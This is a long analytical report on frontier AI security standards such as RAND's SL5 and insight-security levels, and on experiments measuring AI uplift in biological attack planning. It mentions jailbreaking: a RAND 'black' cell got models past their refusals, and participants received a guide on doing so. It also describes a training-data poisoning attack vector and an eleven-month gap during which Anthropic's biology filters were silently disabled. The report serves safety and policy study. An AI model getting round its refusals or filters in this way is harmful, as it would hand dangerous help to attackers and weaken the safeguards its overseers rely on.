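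Anthropic designed its ASL-3 protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, according to a security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). The protections don't cover sophisticated insiders, or states that combine several previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic says no frontier developer, itself included, can yet stop those attackers. In RAND's terms, Anthropic appears to defend against most of OC3 but not OC4, although the company doesn't make this comparison.

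Anthropic listed ten controls on its model weights, including limits on outgoing data and two-person approval for access. It removed caveats about six of them from the public version without identifying which six. The company has good reason to withhold the caveats, since attackers could exploit them, but without them outsiders can't use the list to work out its security level.

Anthropic expects protecting its model weights to get harder. It is adding computing power from providers whose security varies, and its models' abilities are improving faster than its defences. The incentive to steal weights also rises as the company blocks other ways of gaining access to its models' abilities, such as opening false accounts or training a copy on a model's answers.

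### The SL5 standard

Thiergart and Philip Reiner, chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology, lead the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit founded in March 2025. The task force grew from about 40 people in May 2025 to a technical group of about 100, with security engineers from AI companies, government specialists and data centre firms, plus a separate group of executives. It wants AI companies to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to switch it on within six months of deciding to. RAND's estimate of five years from 2024 gives about the same date.

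Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues published a preliminary version of the *SL5 Standard for AI Security* in March 2026. The standard keeps RAND's definition of SL5, including its description of the attackers, but extends it beyond the theft of weights. It also covers research secrets, data that an attacker could use to corrupt a model, and outputs that a rival could use to copy one, and it treats sabotage as a threat.

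The main example is a company close to automating AI research, which would earn more by using its best model internally than by selling access to it. A company that uses a model only for its own research can keep it off the internet, which partly avoids the problem that led RAND to call SL5 unachievable in 2024. The problem remains for a company that also wants to sell access to the model.

The standard requires a network with no connection to the outside world. Within it, sealed "weight enclaves" contain the computers that work directly with the most sensitive models. Each enclave must be in a single building and run only code that the company has tested and cryptographically signed. Hardware must also limit how fast data can leave. If the limit were one megabit per second, copying out a terabyte of weights would take about three months, even if every other defence had failed.

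Thiergart and colleagues based the building requirements on the rules for rooms where US officials handle their most sensitive intelligence:

- continuous walls, floors and ceilings, with no windows unless safety codes require them
- shielding against radio signals that could reveal what a computer is doing, and no wireless devices
- entrances with two interlocking doors, so that nobody can follow someone else in
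- alarms that guards answer within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how staff store the material
- at least two authorised people present at all times

This first version mainly covers work that takes years to prepare, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It is written as additions to NIST's existing catalogue of security controls, which many high-security organisations already use.

Several parts of the standard may not work. Companies often spread training across distant sites, but the standard requires large transfers between enclaves to travel on encrypted drives, which could make such training infeasible. Nvidia's Blackwell chips rely on the host computer for some of their protection, and commercial chip makers don't promise that their chips will withstand physical attacks. The standard tells companies to screen all incoming data for hidden attacks on their models, though it says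 the best available methods can't stop sophisticated attackers. It also says private companies probably can't vet staff well enough without government help.

The standard's acknowledgments include Rob Joyce, a former cybersecurity director at the National Security Agency, and Dane Stuckey, OpenAI's security chief, although OpenAI leaves the levels out of its policy. Jason Clinton, Vijay Bolina and Phil Venables had also advised RAND in 2024. The standard therefore shows that people inside the companies take SL5 seriously, but it isn't an independent check on whether RAND's idea was sound.

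### Whether any defence can stop a top state

Some of RAND's own experts thought that no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. Other sceptics argue that if a top state gives the theft high priority, nothing will protect a file in regular use for two years, and the only safe course is not to create the model. A technical reason for their doubt is that a chip must decrypt the weights to use them, so a readable copy exists somewhere whenever the model is running.

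Thiergart agrees that nobody can contain a superhuman AI system indefinitely, but argues that strong defences would buy time and could make attacks "a lot more expensive". This matters because even the most capable states can run only a handful of OC5 operations, so a company that forces a state to use one makes it give up something else it badly wants.

This reply is weakest in the case most central to the SL5 standard, the theft of a model that can automate AI research. Such a model might be worth more to a state than any other target, so the state might willingly pay the extra cost. Delay would still be useful, because a stolen model loses value as newer ones replace it. The more modest aim of imposing cost and delay is therefore easier to defend than a promise of safety, and RAND's phrase "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" can be read as either.

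### Whether the levels become paperwork

A company can also meet a written standard without becoming secure. Security specialists have often seen an organisation reject a costly measure, adopt a cheaper one and call the two equivalent. A written policy may also not cover the route an attacker uses.

*Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* describes a gap in a different safeguard, the filters Anthropic uses to block dangerous biological requests. From May 2025 to April 2026, these filters blocked nothing in the traffic from outside firms hired to rate its models' answers. About 50,000 people had this access. The setting that turned off blocking also turned off the record of what the filters would have caught, so the company didn't notice for eleven months. A later review found no evidence of concerning misuse. An auditor who read only the written policy would have missed the gap.

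Google DeepMind adopted only RAND's goals, citing the researchers' warning that their benchmarks were not compliance rules. This avoids treating security as a checklist, but outsiders can't easily check whether a company has met a goal. Thiergart and colleagues give more detail, but they let a company's own chief security officer or site security manager approve its protected rooms. An outside approver would make a claim to SL5 more credible. So would realistic attacks by independent red teams that could publish whether they had reached the weights without revealing how.

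### How much security slows research

Google DeepMind mentions harm to innovation when explaining most of its recommended levels. It recommends SL3 rather than a stricter level for a model that speeds up AI research, partly because it expects the speedup to come from whole systems of models and working methods, which a thief wouldn't get from the weights alone.

Thiergart gives practical reasons why companies can't simply copy government security. US security clearances take too long, many technical staff aren't US citizens, and few engineers want to move to a remote data centre. Dividing information as strictly as US agencies do would reduce the companies' productivity too much. Thiergart suggests that governments reward higher security with cheaper power or exemptions from building rules, which would offset some of the cost for a company that improved its security before its competitors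 did.

The task force's other answer is to prepare early and accept the full restrictions only when a model justifies them. This makes sense for buildings and chips, which take years to design, but it is riskier for work habits, because staff used to sharing everything would have six months to learn to work in sealed rooms.

Developers sometimes accept delays for safety. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach 'Critical' Cyber Threshold*, OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run in 2026 while it strengthened its safeguards. But OpenAI was worried about the models' own behaviour during training and testing, and a company may respond more readily to a danger it can observe than to a theft it might never detect.

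### Guarding ideas

Thiergart's example of poor security at a leading company was an engineer who took more than 500 documents about chip design from Google. Limiting the flow of data from a weight enclave wouldn't have prevented that. RAND addressed this kind of theft in a report published on 20 July 2026, which it started itself and paid for with gifts and its own income.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues define algorithmic insights as new techniques, methods or design knowledge that materially improve AI systems. Some, such as the transformer design behind modern language models, concern how a model is built and trained. Others improve a model after its main training or make it cheaper to run. Between 2012 and 2023, such improvements halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months, which is equivalent to almost tripling a developer's computing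 power every year.

Ideas are harder to guard than weights because they are small and many people need them. A developer can keep weights on a few servers, but an idea may be in code on a laptop, in slides, in messages and in the memories of everyone who worked on it. A page of text can be sent out of a building in a fraction of a second at one megabit per second. Participants in RAND's study said a breakthrough as important as the transformer could leak in an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party.

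However, a stolen idea is less immediately useful than stolen weights, because the thief still needs chips, data and skilled engineers to build a model with it. Others may also soon discover the same idea. The researchers take no position on which ideas companies should keep secret, since publishing some of them would benefit the world more.

The team identified 44 attack vectors in the same nine categories as before. Most came from the 2024 study, but six were new:

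- getting information from former employees
- drawing insights out of staff in conversation
- watching or listening from outside a building
- watching or listening from inside it
- reading a screen over someone's shoulder
- corrupting training data so that a model collects or leaks secrets

Ten experts attended a workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and another ten contributed separately. They answered yes or no to whether each attack was feasible, and the researchers combined the answers into scores from 1 to 5. A high score may therefore mean only that most experts thought an attack could work, not that it usually would.

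The experts thought even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords, badly configured systems, former employees and tampered open-source software. These attacks rely mostly on the defender's mistakes. Human intelligence worried the experts most, since an employee can give away a secret at a conference without realising it.

### Compartments and their cost

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues organise their defences around compartmentalisation, dividing information so that each person can reach only the parts they need. One spy or careless employee can then reveal only part of what the company knows. The five insight security levels (ISL1 to ISL5) use the same five classes of attacker as RAND's levels for model weights, and each adds to the defences in the weight level with the same number.

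| Level | How the company divides information |
|---|---|
| ISL1 | A few extra measures beyond the defences for weights |
| ISL2 | Teams informally share sensitive research only with people who need it |
| ISL3 | Formal compartments have codewords, lists of authorised people and their own confidentiality agreements |
| ISL4 | Encryption and the operating system separate compartments, so even privileged users can't read files in another |
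| ISL5 | Nobody works across the most sensitive compartments, which also have separate suppliers |

A company could start most of the work for the first three levels now, though staff would notice the restrictions at ISL3, such as a ban on using personal devices for research.

ISL4 would require employees to report certain relationships, follow strict rules on foreign travel, and let the company review their publications. They could work remotely only from approved fixed locations, and guards would screen them as they left secure areas. The company would require them to take holidays, partly so that colleagues covering for them might notice something suspicious. It would also stop using AI coding assistants that run on outside computers.

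At ISL5, staff could do protected research only at approved secure sites, which might include living quarters. The company might need a vetting process equivalent to government clearance and several isolated, shielded facilities, which could take years to build and approve. It would have to follow its security rules even when breaking them would be the quickest way to fix a failed system.

The rule might do the most harm to the research itself. AI researchers often make progress by combining ideas from different areas, such as a new training method and a better way to select data. The rule guards against spies by keeping people from learning both ideas, so honest researchers can't see that the two fit together.

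The experts generally didn't dispute the need for security or these costs, but they disagreed about whether the protection was worth it. Some with a background in ordinary cybersecurity doubted that soundproofing and shielded rooms were necessary or good value, while most from the intelligence community considered them essential. The intelligence specialists may know of attacks that never became public, or they may be used to working in such buildings.

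A company can choose different security levels for its weights and its ideas. The researchers give the example of protecting weights at level 4 and ideas at level 2. This would avoid most of the disruption to research, but a state that could not steal the company's current model might still learn how to build the next one.

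## The 2023–24 experiment on AI and biological attack planning

RAND's security levels matter only if a stolen model could do serious harm. In the summer of 2023, another RAND team tested whether chatbots might help people plan a biological attack. Researchers played the attackers and wrote plans, some using a chatbot and the internet and others using only the internet. Expert judges found no clear difference in quality between the two sets of plans and rated none of them workable.

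*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, by Mouton, Lucas and Guest, reported the final results in January 2024, after an interim report in October 2023. Mouton is an engineer, Lucas is a political scientist, and Guest is a social statistician who was then an AI policy fellow at RAND. Gifts and RAND's own income paid for the study, so it had no government client. Jeff Alstott oversaw the group of projects that included the study.

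The models tested are long out of date, so the results are now of historical interest. In 2025, RAND published the opposite conclusion about newer models in Brent and McKelvey's *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*.

An earlier exercise shows why the internet-only groups were important. In 2023 Soice and colleagues gave chatbots to small groups of students with no scientific training, and concluded that the technology would make pandemic agents widely accessible. But *The Reality of AI and Biorisk* (Peppin, Reuel and colleagues, 2024) points out that no students tried the same task with only a search engine, so the exercise could show that chatbots gave out worrying information but couldn't measure uplift.

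### How the exercise worked

RAND called each three-person team a cell. It suggested that each of the twelve main cells include a strategist, someone with experience in biology and someone with experience of language models. Not all of them knew much about past biological attacks. Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy, helped design and run the exercise.

Each of the four scenarios had an attacker, an aim, a target population and a set of resources. The attackers were a doomsday cult, a domestic terrorist group, a terrorist faction helping its political allies, and a private military company. Three cells worked on each scenario. One had only the internet, one had the internet and a model that RAND called LLM A, and one had the internet and a second model, LLM B. RAND assigned the cells at random.

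The cells had seven weeks, and each member could spend up to 80 hours on the task. They could use only English-language sources, and RAND barred them from printed material and the dark web. Cells with a model used it through a chat window and received a two-page guide that included advice on getting past refusals.

Four experts in biology and four in security judged the plans. The biologists scored biological feasibility and the security experts scored operational feasibility, from 1 for an unworkable plan to 9 for a flawless one. They scored alone at first, then met for two days. For each plan, the judge who gave the lowest score explained that score, followed by the judge who gave the highest. After a discussion, everyone scored the plan again. Half the judges came from RAND or Gryphon, as did everyone who played an attacker.

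Mouton and colleagues combined the two scores into a measure they called viability, the geometric mean of biological and operational feasibility (the square root of their product). One cell with model A, for example, scored 1.25 for biology and 4.50 for operations, which gives a viability of 2.37. An ordinary average would be 2.88. An attack needs both parts to work, so the geometric mean gives a lopsided plan a lower score. The choice of mean hardly affected the comparison, since ordinary averages give almost the same gap between cells with and without a model.

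### Results

Viability averaged 3.52 for the four internet-only cells and 3.30 for the eight with a model, which is 0.22 points lower. The p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models made no difference, chance would produce a gap at least this large about 64 percent of the time. The difference was therefore not statistically significant by the usual standard, which requires a p-value below 0.05.

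| Scenario | Internet only | With model A | With model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.21 | 2.87 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 4.32 | 5.11 | 3.24 |
| 3 | 3.57 | 2.37 | 3.24 |
| 4 | 2.99 | 4.22 | 3.37 |
| Average | 3.52 | 3.64 | 2.96 |

Cells with model A scored 0.12 points higher than the internet-only cells (p = 0.87), and cells with model B scored 0.56 points lower (p = 0.25). Model A's lead depends on scenario 4, where the internet-only cell used the first page of its plan to dispute the scenario and got the lowest score in its group. Without that scenario, the cells with model A averaged 0.25 points below the internet-only cells.

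Compared with cells without a model, cells with model A scored 0.88 points higher on operational planning (p = 0.14) and 0.50 points lower on biology (p = 0.68). The operational planning result was the closest to a sign of uplift, but Mouton and colleagues thought it might be due to chance, because it was the only one of four such comparisons in which cells with a model scored higher.

All the plans scored below 7, the bottom of the judges' "satisfactory" range. The researchers suggested that the people playing the attackers may have lacked the necessary expertise, that the rules of the exercise may have prevented a realistic plan, or that planning such an attack may be very hard. They conceded that either of the first two problems could have led the experiment to miss a real danger posed by the models.

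### What twelve cells can rule out

A difference that isn't statistically significant may still be real, and the published figures roughly indicate how much help the experiment could have missed. Mouton and colleagues reported a t-value of -0.49. A t-value is the difference divided by its standard error, which measures how far chance typically moves the result. Dividing the difference of -0.22 by -0.49 gives a standard error of about 0.45. With so few cells, a 95 percent confidence interval extends about 2.25 standard errors in each direction, from roughly -1.2 to +0.8 points. The interval is this report's calculation, not RAND's.

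A gain of about 0.8 points is therefore still possible. That would have raised the average internet-only plan to about 4.3, the score of the best internet-only cell. A plan with that score still has multiple flaws on RAND's scale, so even that gain would not have made the average plan workable. The experiment is much less informative about model A alone, whose effect, by the same method, could be anything from about -1.8 to +2.0 points.

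The researchers acknowledged the problem, writing that their sample could detect a change of about 1.0 point and that they would need one ten times as large to detect a difference of 0.22. Both figures are somewhat optimistic. An observed gap of about 1.0 would just have reached significance, but if the models' true benefit were 1.0, an experiment this size would miss it about half the time. The t-value grows with the square root of the sample size, so ten times as many cells would raise it only to about 1.55 for a difference of 0.22. Reaching the 1.96 needed for significance in a large sample would take about 16 times as many cells, or nearly 200.

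The main comparison involved 36 people who produced twelve plans, only four of them without a model. Readers can easily overestimate this sample because other papers give larger totals. Peppin and colleagues list 45 people, and *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026), which reports a trial with 527 teams, lists 15 cells beside the p-value of 0.64. Both totals include three extra cells that were not used in that calculation. Meta handled sample size better in a similar trial described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), running a preliminary study first to work out how many teams it needed.

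### Who was in each cell

Most of the variation seems to have come from differences among the people in the cells. Some cells knew more than others about the relevant research, had more competing commitments, or interpreted their scenario's goal less ambitiously. The judges mostly agreed with one another before they met, so adding more judges would have helped less than adding more cells.

The extra cells, all of which worked on scenario 3 and had a model, show how large these differences could be. RAND gave two of them, the "crimson" cells, to people with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models. Their plans ranked lowest and third-lowest of all fifteen. (RAND gives the lowest viability score as 1.25, though that cell's component scores, 3.00 and 1.25, work out at 1.94. It comes last either way.)

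Many biosecurity experts worry most about people like these, because a chatbot might supply the knowledge they lack. The result suggests that the models of 2023 couldn't make them competent planners. But RAND had no crimson cell with only internet access, so the models may still have improved plans that would otherwise have been even worse. Comparing the crimson cells with better-qualified ones can't show whether they did.

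RAND added the third extra cell, the "black" cell, after seeing other cells struggle to get useful answers. Its members were skilled at jailbreaking (getting a model to answer questions it is trained to refuse) but had no biological or operational background. They scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen cells and nearly twice the average of the two main cells that had a model in the same scenario.

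The researchers concluded from the chat records and interviews that this result was not evidence of uplift. The black cell's members had read the academic literature carefully and did not rely on the model for the central parts of their plan. They also started late. Only four experts scored their plan, and they did so without the two-day meeting that lowered the other plans' scores by more than 0.50 on average. A similar reduction would have put the black cell below the best of the main cells.

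Walsh (2024) concluded in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that who is on a team probably matters more than whether it has a chatbot. He also wanted researchers to compare why plans failed, because two plans with the same low score may have different faults. Safeguards could then focus on the steps where people most needed help.

### Refusals, print and laboratory work

Model A often refused to answer detailed questions, and its users went back to Google. Model B was more willing, but its answers came in small pieces and users had to check them. One cell told RAND that model B had given it the information it needed, but that cell received the lowest score of the twelve main cells. Asking testers whether a model was useful is therefore a poor substitute for judging their work.

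The refusals limit what the experiment can show. Mouton and colleagues tested models with their safeguards in place, but none that had been retrained to remove them. Sella Nevo's team at RAND was worried about such retraining when it studied the theft of model weights. The black cell only partly addresses this gap, because getting a model to answer despite its safeguards is different from using one that never refuses. The researchers noted that in 2023 a model without safeguards might also have been less capable.

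The ban on printed material probably made the models look more useful than they were. Their training data may have included books that the internet-only cells weren't allowed to open, in which case an attacker with a good library would have gained less from a model than the experiment implies. The ban therefore makes it less likely that the experiment missed a large benefit.

The exercise involved no laboratory work. The judges scored written plans, which don't show whether their writers could carry them out. If the practical work is the main obstacle, better planning might barely change the danger. But a model might be most useful when an experiment goes wrong and the attacker needs advice, and the exercise could not measure that.

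Mouton and colleagues cited the Global Terrorism Database to show how difficult biological attacks are. Of 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years, 36 used a biological weapon, with an average of 0.25 deaths per attack and a median of zero. They give the share as 0.0001 percent, but it is about 0.017 percent, or one attack in 5,800, which is still very rare. This record is weak evidence about AI, because past attacks would be a poor guide to future ones if a model removed the obstacles that made them fail.

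RAND didn't name the models, to keep readers from drawing conclusions about a particular product from individual examples. Walsh objected that this made it hard to compare the results with other studies or to learn which kinds of model were more dangerous. RAND depended on AI companies for secure access. Walsh noted that nonprofit researchers can't count on getting unreleased or modified models, and that companies testing their own models have an apparent conflict of interest.

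### The interim report

RAND published its interim report two weeks before President Biden signed his executive order on AI. RAND's 17 October newsletter, *Could AI Be Misused to Plan Biological Attacks?* (2023), introduced the report and warned that attacks that once failed for lack of knowledge might succeed with AI. The report's abstract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *The AI and Biological Weapons Threat*, was more cautious. It said AI could generate concerning text but left the effect on real operations to future research.

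People already worried about AI could cite the text the models had produced, and their opponents could reply that RAND had not yet shown it to be worse than what anyone could find online. According to DailyAI, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, criticised the report in November. In December, the House Science Committee complained that it lacked academic peer review.

The final report answered some of these complaints. Mouton and colleagues quoted the committee's call for "quantitative metrics, test methods, and accountability tools" as a reason for their work. They also cited Deborah Raji's remark that people could "literally Google" such information and compared the remark with what one of their own cells had found. After reading all the chat records, they distinguished "unfortunate" outputs, which were inappropriate or troubling, from harmful ones, which would substantially increase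 the danger an attacker posed. They found several unfortunate outputs but no harmful ones, since similar information was already online.

This was an awkward finding for RAND's leaders. While his own centre's exercise was still running, Alstott had warned senators that existing models could assist with biological attacks. The two statements can both be true, because a model can assist an attacker without being better than a search engine. But RAND published the report even though it greatly weakened his warning, which is better evidence of the researchers' independence than a general promise that donors don't influence findings.

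### How people used the final report

RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024) announced the final results to policy readers on 25 January. Walsh thought the accompanying press release might have overstated the findings by concluding that language models don't make a biological attack by nonstate actors any more likely. The researchers had tested only planning, and they wrote in the report itself that their results "do not and could not disprove the existence of risk".

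Sceptics still cited the randomised experiment. DailyAI presented it as support for LeCun, and Peppin and colleagues used it to argue that the available evidence didn't support popular fears about AI and biological weapons. They quoted a similar conclusion from the National Security Commission on Emerging Biotechnology, also from January 2024. Several members of Peppin's group worked for Cohere or Mistral, AI developers with an interest in lighter rules, though others worked at universities and research institutes.

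Peppin and colleagues called RAND's findings exploratory. They also noted that Gryphon took part in all three studies they found that compared a chatbot with the internet, so the agreement between those studies is less independent than it looks. But their summary table lists a "non-significant increase in risk" for all three, although RAND measured a slight decrease.

Those who wanted stricter rules quoted the report's caveats instead. Mouton and colleagues had not measured how far the models were from being useful to an attacker, and wrote that the danger might lie "just beyond" what the models could do. Supporters of stricter rules therefore saw the 2023 null result as a reason to repeat the test on each new model, and perhaps to restrict models before one failed it.

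In July 2024, the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, published a report with its recommendations on models whose weights anyone can download. NTIA cited RAND's study several times in the report's *Public Safety* chapter, using it to support a cautious statement that it was unclear how much open models added to what people could find elsewhere. NTIA then wrote, without citing a study, that no current model offered uplift over the internet.

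NTIA concluded that there wasn't enough evidence to justify restricting open weights at that time, and recommended that the government keep monitoring the risks. RAND's experiment gives this conclusion only limited support. The main danger of an open model is that users can remove its safeguards, but every cell in the experiment that had a model used one with its safeguards in place. NTIA acknowledged that earlier tests might not cover every open model and asked for more research.

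## Later measurements of biological and cyber uplift

RAND's first experiment found no clear sign that people planned biological attacks better with a chatbot than with the internet alone. In June 2025, two other RAND researchers, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey, argued that existing AI models already increased the risk of biological weapons. They had newer models to work with, and they checked whether a model could correctly explain laboratory work, whereas the first experiment compared people with and without a model.

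After the first experiment, RAND (2024) wrote that it would make future tests more sensitive by adding models and researchers and removing unhelpful variation. Its biology studies of 2025 and 2026 added models but mostly did not include human participants. RAND's large trial with human participants in this period, which the British government commissioned, was about cyberattacks.

### The dispute over tacit knowledge

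Tacit knowledge is know-how that people can't easily put into words, such as the skills a biologist picks up over years in a laboratory. It is one of the main reasons to doubt that chatbots help people make biological weapons, because a chatbot can't use words to teach a skill that nobody can describe.

Brent and McKelvey think this barrier is much weaker than safety assessments assume. Their main historical example is the Norwegian ultranationalist Anders Breivik, who had no scientific training but learned enough chemistry from the internet to build a bomb. According to *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026), a University of Virginia commentary, they spend a whole chapter on him. Breivik had to choose between methods and repeatedly solve problems that his written sources hadn't prepared him for. Brent and McKelvey say his work was more complex than the laboratory techniques used on animal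 viruses. They conclude that tacit knowledge consists of separate abilities, and that a model may be able to give guidance on each.

Brent and McKelvey then held written conversations with three models from 2024: Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The test case was recovering live poliovirus from synthetic DNA. They judged that all three gave accurate guidance and that the result applies to other viruses.

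One accurate explanation in conversations like these is enough to disprove the claim that models can't explain this kind of work. But the conversations can't measure uplift, because no control group tried the same task without a model. Published papers might have explained it equally well, which is why RAND's 2023 team had classed none of its models' answers as harmful. Brent and McKelvey could also tell a good answer from a bad one, which a novice might not be able to do.

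The two studies therefore contradict each other more in their conclusions than in their data. Models could have become much better at explaining biology between 2023 and 2024 without giving a novice much advantage over a search engine. Brent and McKelvey claim in their title that models increase the risk of an attack, but accurate conversations alone are not enough evidence for that claim.

The June 2025 version, *Contemporary AI foundation models increase biological weapons risk*, called for better benchmarks but warned that the window for using them "may have already closed". In the December summary, the two researchers wrote only that broader measures might still be needed, but they still wrote that models could already guide "motivated users" to develop biological weapons. RAND published the final version in a series for perspectives on policy, not as a research report, although it says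 both are peer reviewed.

Sonia Ben Ouagrham-Gormley, who teaches biodefence at George Mason University, makes the opposing case in *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*. She criticises analysts who treat tacit knowledge as laboratory tips that could be written down. Her best example is a Soviet anthrax weapon. An institute in Russia designed it, then sent samples and extensive instructions to a factory in Kazakhstan, which took five years to produce it. The factory's staff filled the gaps in the instructions only when the Russian designers came to work beside them, and they needed three more years to adapt the process to local equipment and conditions.

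Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that some of this knowledge belongs to teams and organisations, so no single person has all of it. She adds that novices can't tell when a model's instructions are wrong, and that making a pathogen is only an early stage in making a weapon.

Each side's historical example is somewhat skewed towards its own argument. Breivik is a single case, which Brent and McKelvey chose because he succeeded, and explosives don't die or become contaminated as living organisms do. The Soviet factory had to manufacture a weapon for an army, which a small group might never attempt. Jia, Bostock, Mak and colleagues (2026), scientists at the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, make the point about the Soviet factory more generally in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*. They write that the simplest route to misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so a lack of experience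 is weak protection.

Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, an analysis for the research institute Epoch AI, narrowed the disagreement to skills that people learn by doing, which written tests can't measure however hard the questions are. A poor score on such a test suggests that a model adds little danger, but a good score is hard to interpret. Ho and Berg concluded that resolving the disagreement would probably require testing novices in a real laboratory.

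### Novices in the laboratory

Active Site, a research group in Cambridge, Massachusetts, did so that summer. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial with 153 people who had little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and the leading AI models, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests.

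Participants worked alone for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers told them what to achieve but not how, and participants chose their materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. Three core tasks (growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus) represented the main stages of making a virus from a known genetic sequence.

Four of the 77 people with AI completed all three core tasks (5.2 percent), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6 percent). The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.76), but with only nine successes in total, the trial provided little evidence about moderate effects. By a rough calculation, if AI had doubled the success rate from 6.6 percent, a trial of this size would have failed to detect the effect more than half the time.

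People with AI did better on several smaller measures. In the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent of them succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others (p = 0.059), and they succeeded about six days sooner. Hong and colleagues also divided the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. When they pooled all five tasks in the trial, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely. The 95 percent range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the effect could have been anything from a modest decrease to a large increase. They chose the pooled analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, and choosing it afterward makes it weaker evidence than the main result.

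A co-author wrote in a post for METR that the result surprised most biologists and forecasters, and that several then lowered their estimates of the risk. Models had already beaten experts on written virology tests, so many people had expected them to help novices more.

### Novices at a computer

Scale AI, which supplies data and tests for AI developers, worked with SecureBio on a study that found what those people had expected. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices difficult biology problems from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95 percent interval, 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores.

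The sample was small. Ten people without a science background did the written problems, alternating between using AI and working without it. Another 47, who had technical training and could program, typically did one long task each. Some participants had experience in testing language models, which most novices lack. The ratio also doesn't show baseline accuracy. For example, rises from 5 to 21 percent and from 20 to 83 percent are both roughly fourfold, but they would have very different implications for security.

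Differences in model age or safeguards can't easily explain why the two studies disagree. Both used leading models from around mid-2025. Active Site found less uplift even though it had switched off the safety classifiers. Scale AI's participants used models with safeguards, but 89.6 percent of them reported little difficulty getting the information they needed.

The difference between the tasks explains much more. Scale AI's participants had to produce answers, which a language model can do itself, so a novice could do well by copying a good one. Zhang and colleagues found that the models often scored higher alone than when a novice was using them. Active Site's participants had to turn advice into physical work, and one bad batch of cells could wipe out the benefit of a week of good advice. Active Site's main measure also required success at three tasks, whereas Scale AI's gave credit for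 each correct answer.

Neither design measures the danger of a real attack. Active Site's trial could overstate it by providing a fully equipped laboratory, which a terrorist would have to find or build without attracting attention. The trial could also understate it, because a determined attacker might work for much longer than eight weeks and might use the models better. About 40 percent of Active Site's AI group never uploaded a photograph of their work for the models to examine.

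In November 2026, SecureBio and RAND researchers reviewed the Active Site participants' conversations with the models and found that the models had often given incorrect advice (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and colleagues, 2026, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*). Newer 2026 models did better on the same kind of question. This weakens the trial as evidence that novices need tacit knowledge, because people who follow wrong instructions will fail even if correct ones would have been enough.

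The reanalysis is also hard to reconcile with Brent and McKelvey's finding that models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on a similar subject, since novices got poor advice from models released later. The details of the task may explain some of the difference. Hong and colleagues noted that the models were good at giving step-by-step instructions for growing cells but often got DNA sequences and materials wrong. Another likely reason is that experts ask better questions and notice mistakes, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley had argued. If so, a model is less useful to a beginner than its conversations with an expert suggest.

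### Tests without people

Laboratory trials are slow. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, less than some biology benchmarks, but it took four people more than a year. Developers released four new frontier models while it was running. The co-author who wrote for METR proposed running such trials about twice a year and using quicker tests in between. RAND spent much of 2025 and 2026 developing quicker tests.

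In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) tried to replace the human experts who normally mark the answers with an automated grader. They asked 11 models factual questions and had them write instructions for common laboratory techniques. The grader scored the instructions against the researchers' marking scheme. GPT-4 and Claude Opus 3 did best, though both were more than a year old when RAND published the results in June 2025.

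Scores across the 11 models rose with general reasoning ability, which suggests that developers may unintentionally improve a model's biology skills by making it better at reasoning. The automated grader matched human experts in early checks, but Persaud and colleagues wanted a stricter study before relying on it. They also had trouble writing a marking scheme that properly accounted for the order of steps. This is a serious gap in a test of laboratory instructions, because the right steps may not work in the wrong order.

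Biologists use specialised software to predict how viruses will evolve or to design proteins, and most of it is hard for outsiders to operate. *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* (Lee, Worland and colleagues), which RAND published in June 2026, examined whether AI agents could remove that obstacle. Agents are models that can browse the web, run programs and carry out a series of actions. The researchers tested seven models on 61 questions about which tool suits a task. They asked each question three times with a list of 53 tools to choose from and three times without a list, for a total of 366 answers per model.

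Of the 61 questions, 32 described only a function, such as designing a protein. Many models scored close to 80 percent on these, with or without the list, while random guessing from 53 options would rarely succeed. The other 29 described a realistic goal with some potential for harm, and every model did worse on them. The two sets contained different questions, so the added context may not be the only reason for the drop.

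Refusals further lowered the scores of the leading closed-weight models. But models that answered nearly everything still did noticeably worse on the realistic goals, so refusals don't fully explain the lower scores.

Lee and colleagues then had the agents operate two tools, one that predicts which mutations could help a virus escape the immune system and one that designs new proteins. Agents could often run both, but most could not do so consistently. They tended to fail by mishandling data or making mistakes while working unsupervised. Adding biological detail to the instructions didn't reliably help, so an expert might struggle to predict what an agent needs to know.

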